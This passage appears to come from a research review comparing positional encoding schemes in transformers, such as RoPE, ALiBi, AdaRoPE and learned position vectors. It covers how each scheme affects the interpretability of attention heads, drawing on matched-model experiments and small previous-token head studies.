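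The argument that MLA, PoPE and PaPE are easier to interpret is therefore based mainly on their formulas. To test this, researchers would have to explain heads under each scheme and check whether the explanations predict what happens on new texts or after an intervention. They would also have to check whether the term meant to represent only content contains position information from earlier layers, since none of these formulas prevents that.

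### Matched models, but few matched explanations

Other researchers have trained matched models but have not compared explanations of their heads. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared RoPE, p-RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE in four model designs, changing only the position scheme. At 1.3 billion parameters, RoPE and ALiBi performed almost equally, with training losses of 2.452 and 2.451 and average accuracies of 56.7% and 56.8% on seven language tasks. A difference in performance would therefore not much affect a comparison of how well researchers can explain the two models' heads.

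Wang and colleagues' own scheme, AdaRoPE, lets each head learn its rotation frequencies. It performed better than RoPE on average and used the rotation planes more evenly. A head's learned frequencies may give an analyst a clue to its role, and deeper layers tended to learn lower frequencies. But AdaRoPE could also make analysis harder, because a head may have more active planes to explain and the same plane can rotate at different speeds in different heads.

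Lequeu et al. and Hu et al. also compared encodings in models they trained themselves, but they measured how well probes could decode position, not how well anyone could explain an attention head.

Hengyu Li's small models allow a more direct comparison of what can be learned from the weights. Each model had two attention layers with four heads each and used either learned position vectors or RoPE. Five seeds were trained for each scheme. Each sequence followed its own random rule for which token comes after which, with 10% noise, so the models had to infer the rule from earlier examples in the same sequence. All five models with learned vectors took 600 training steps to learn to do this, and the RoPE models took 940 on average.

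Li then forced the matching matrix $M=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ to be almost symmetric, so that swapping the query and key vectors barely changes the score from $M$. A RoPE model could still form a previous-token head, and its preference for different distances looked the same as in an unrestricted model. The rotation distinguished tokens before the query from those after it, which cannot be seen from $M$ alone. In a model with learned position vectors, $M$ and the two residual vectors fully determine the score. This comparison favours added vectors for anyone who wants to read a head from a single matrix, and it has the controls that comparisons of released models lack.

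In the same experiments, the small models with learned vectors used a strongly asymmetric $M$ to find the previous token when trained without restrictions. The previous-token heads of GPT-2 and two larger models with learned vectors have more symmetric matrices. A fair comparison of small models can therefore find an effect of the encoding that is different or absent in larger ones.

A stronger test would use matched models at the scale of Wang and colleagues' RoPE and ALiBi pair, with several seeds for each encoding. Researchers could repeat Redwood Research's replacement test on each model's previous-token and induction heads to see how much of a head's effect a simple rule recovers. None of the comparisons above measured this for different encodings.
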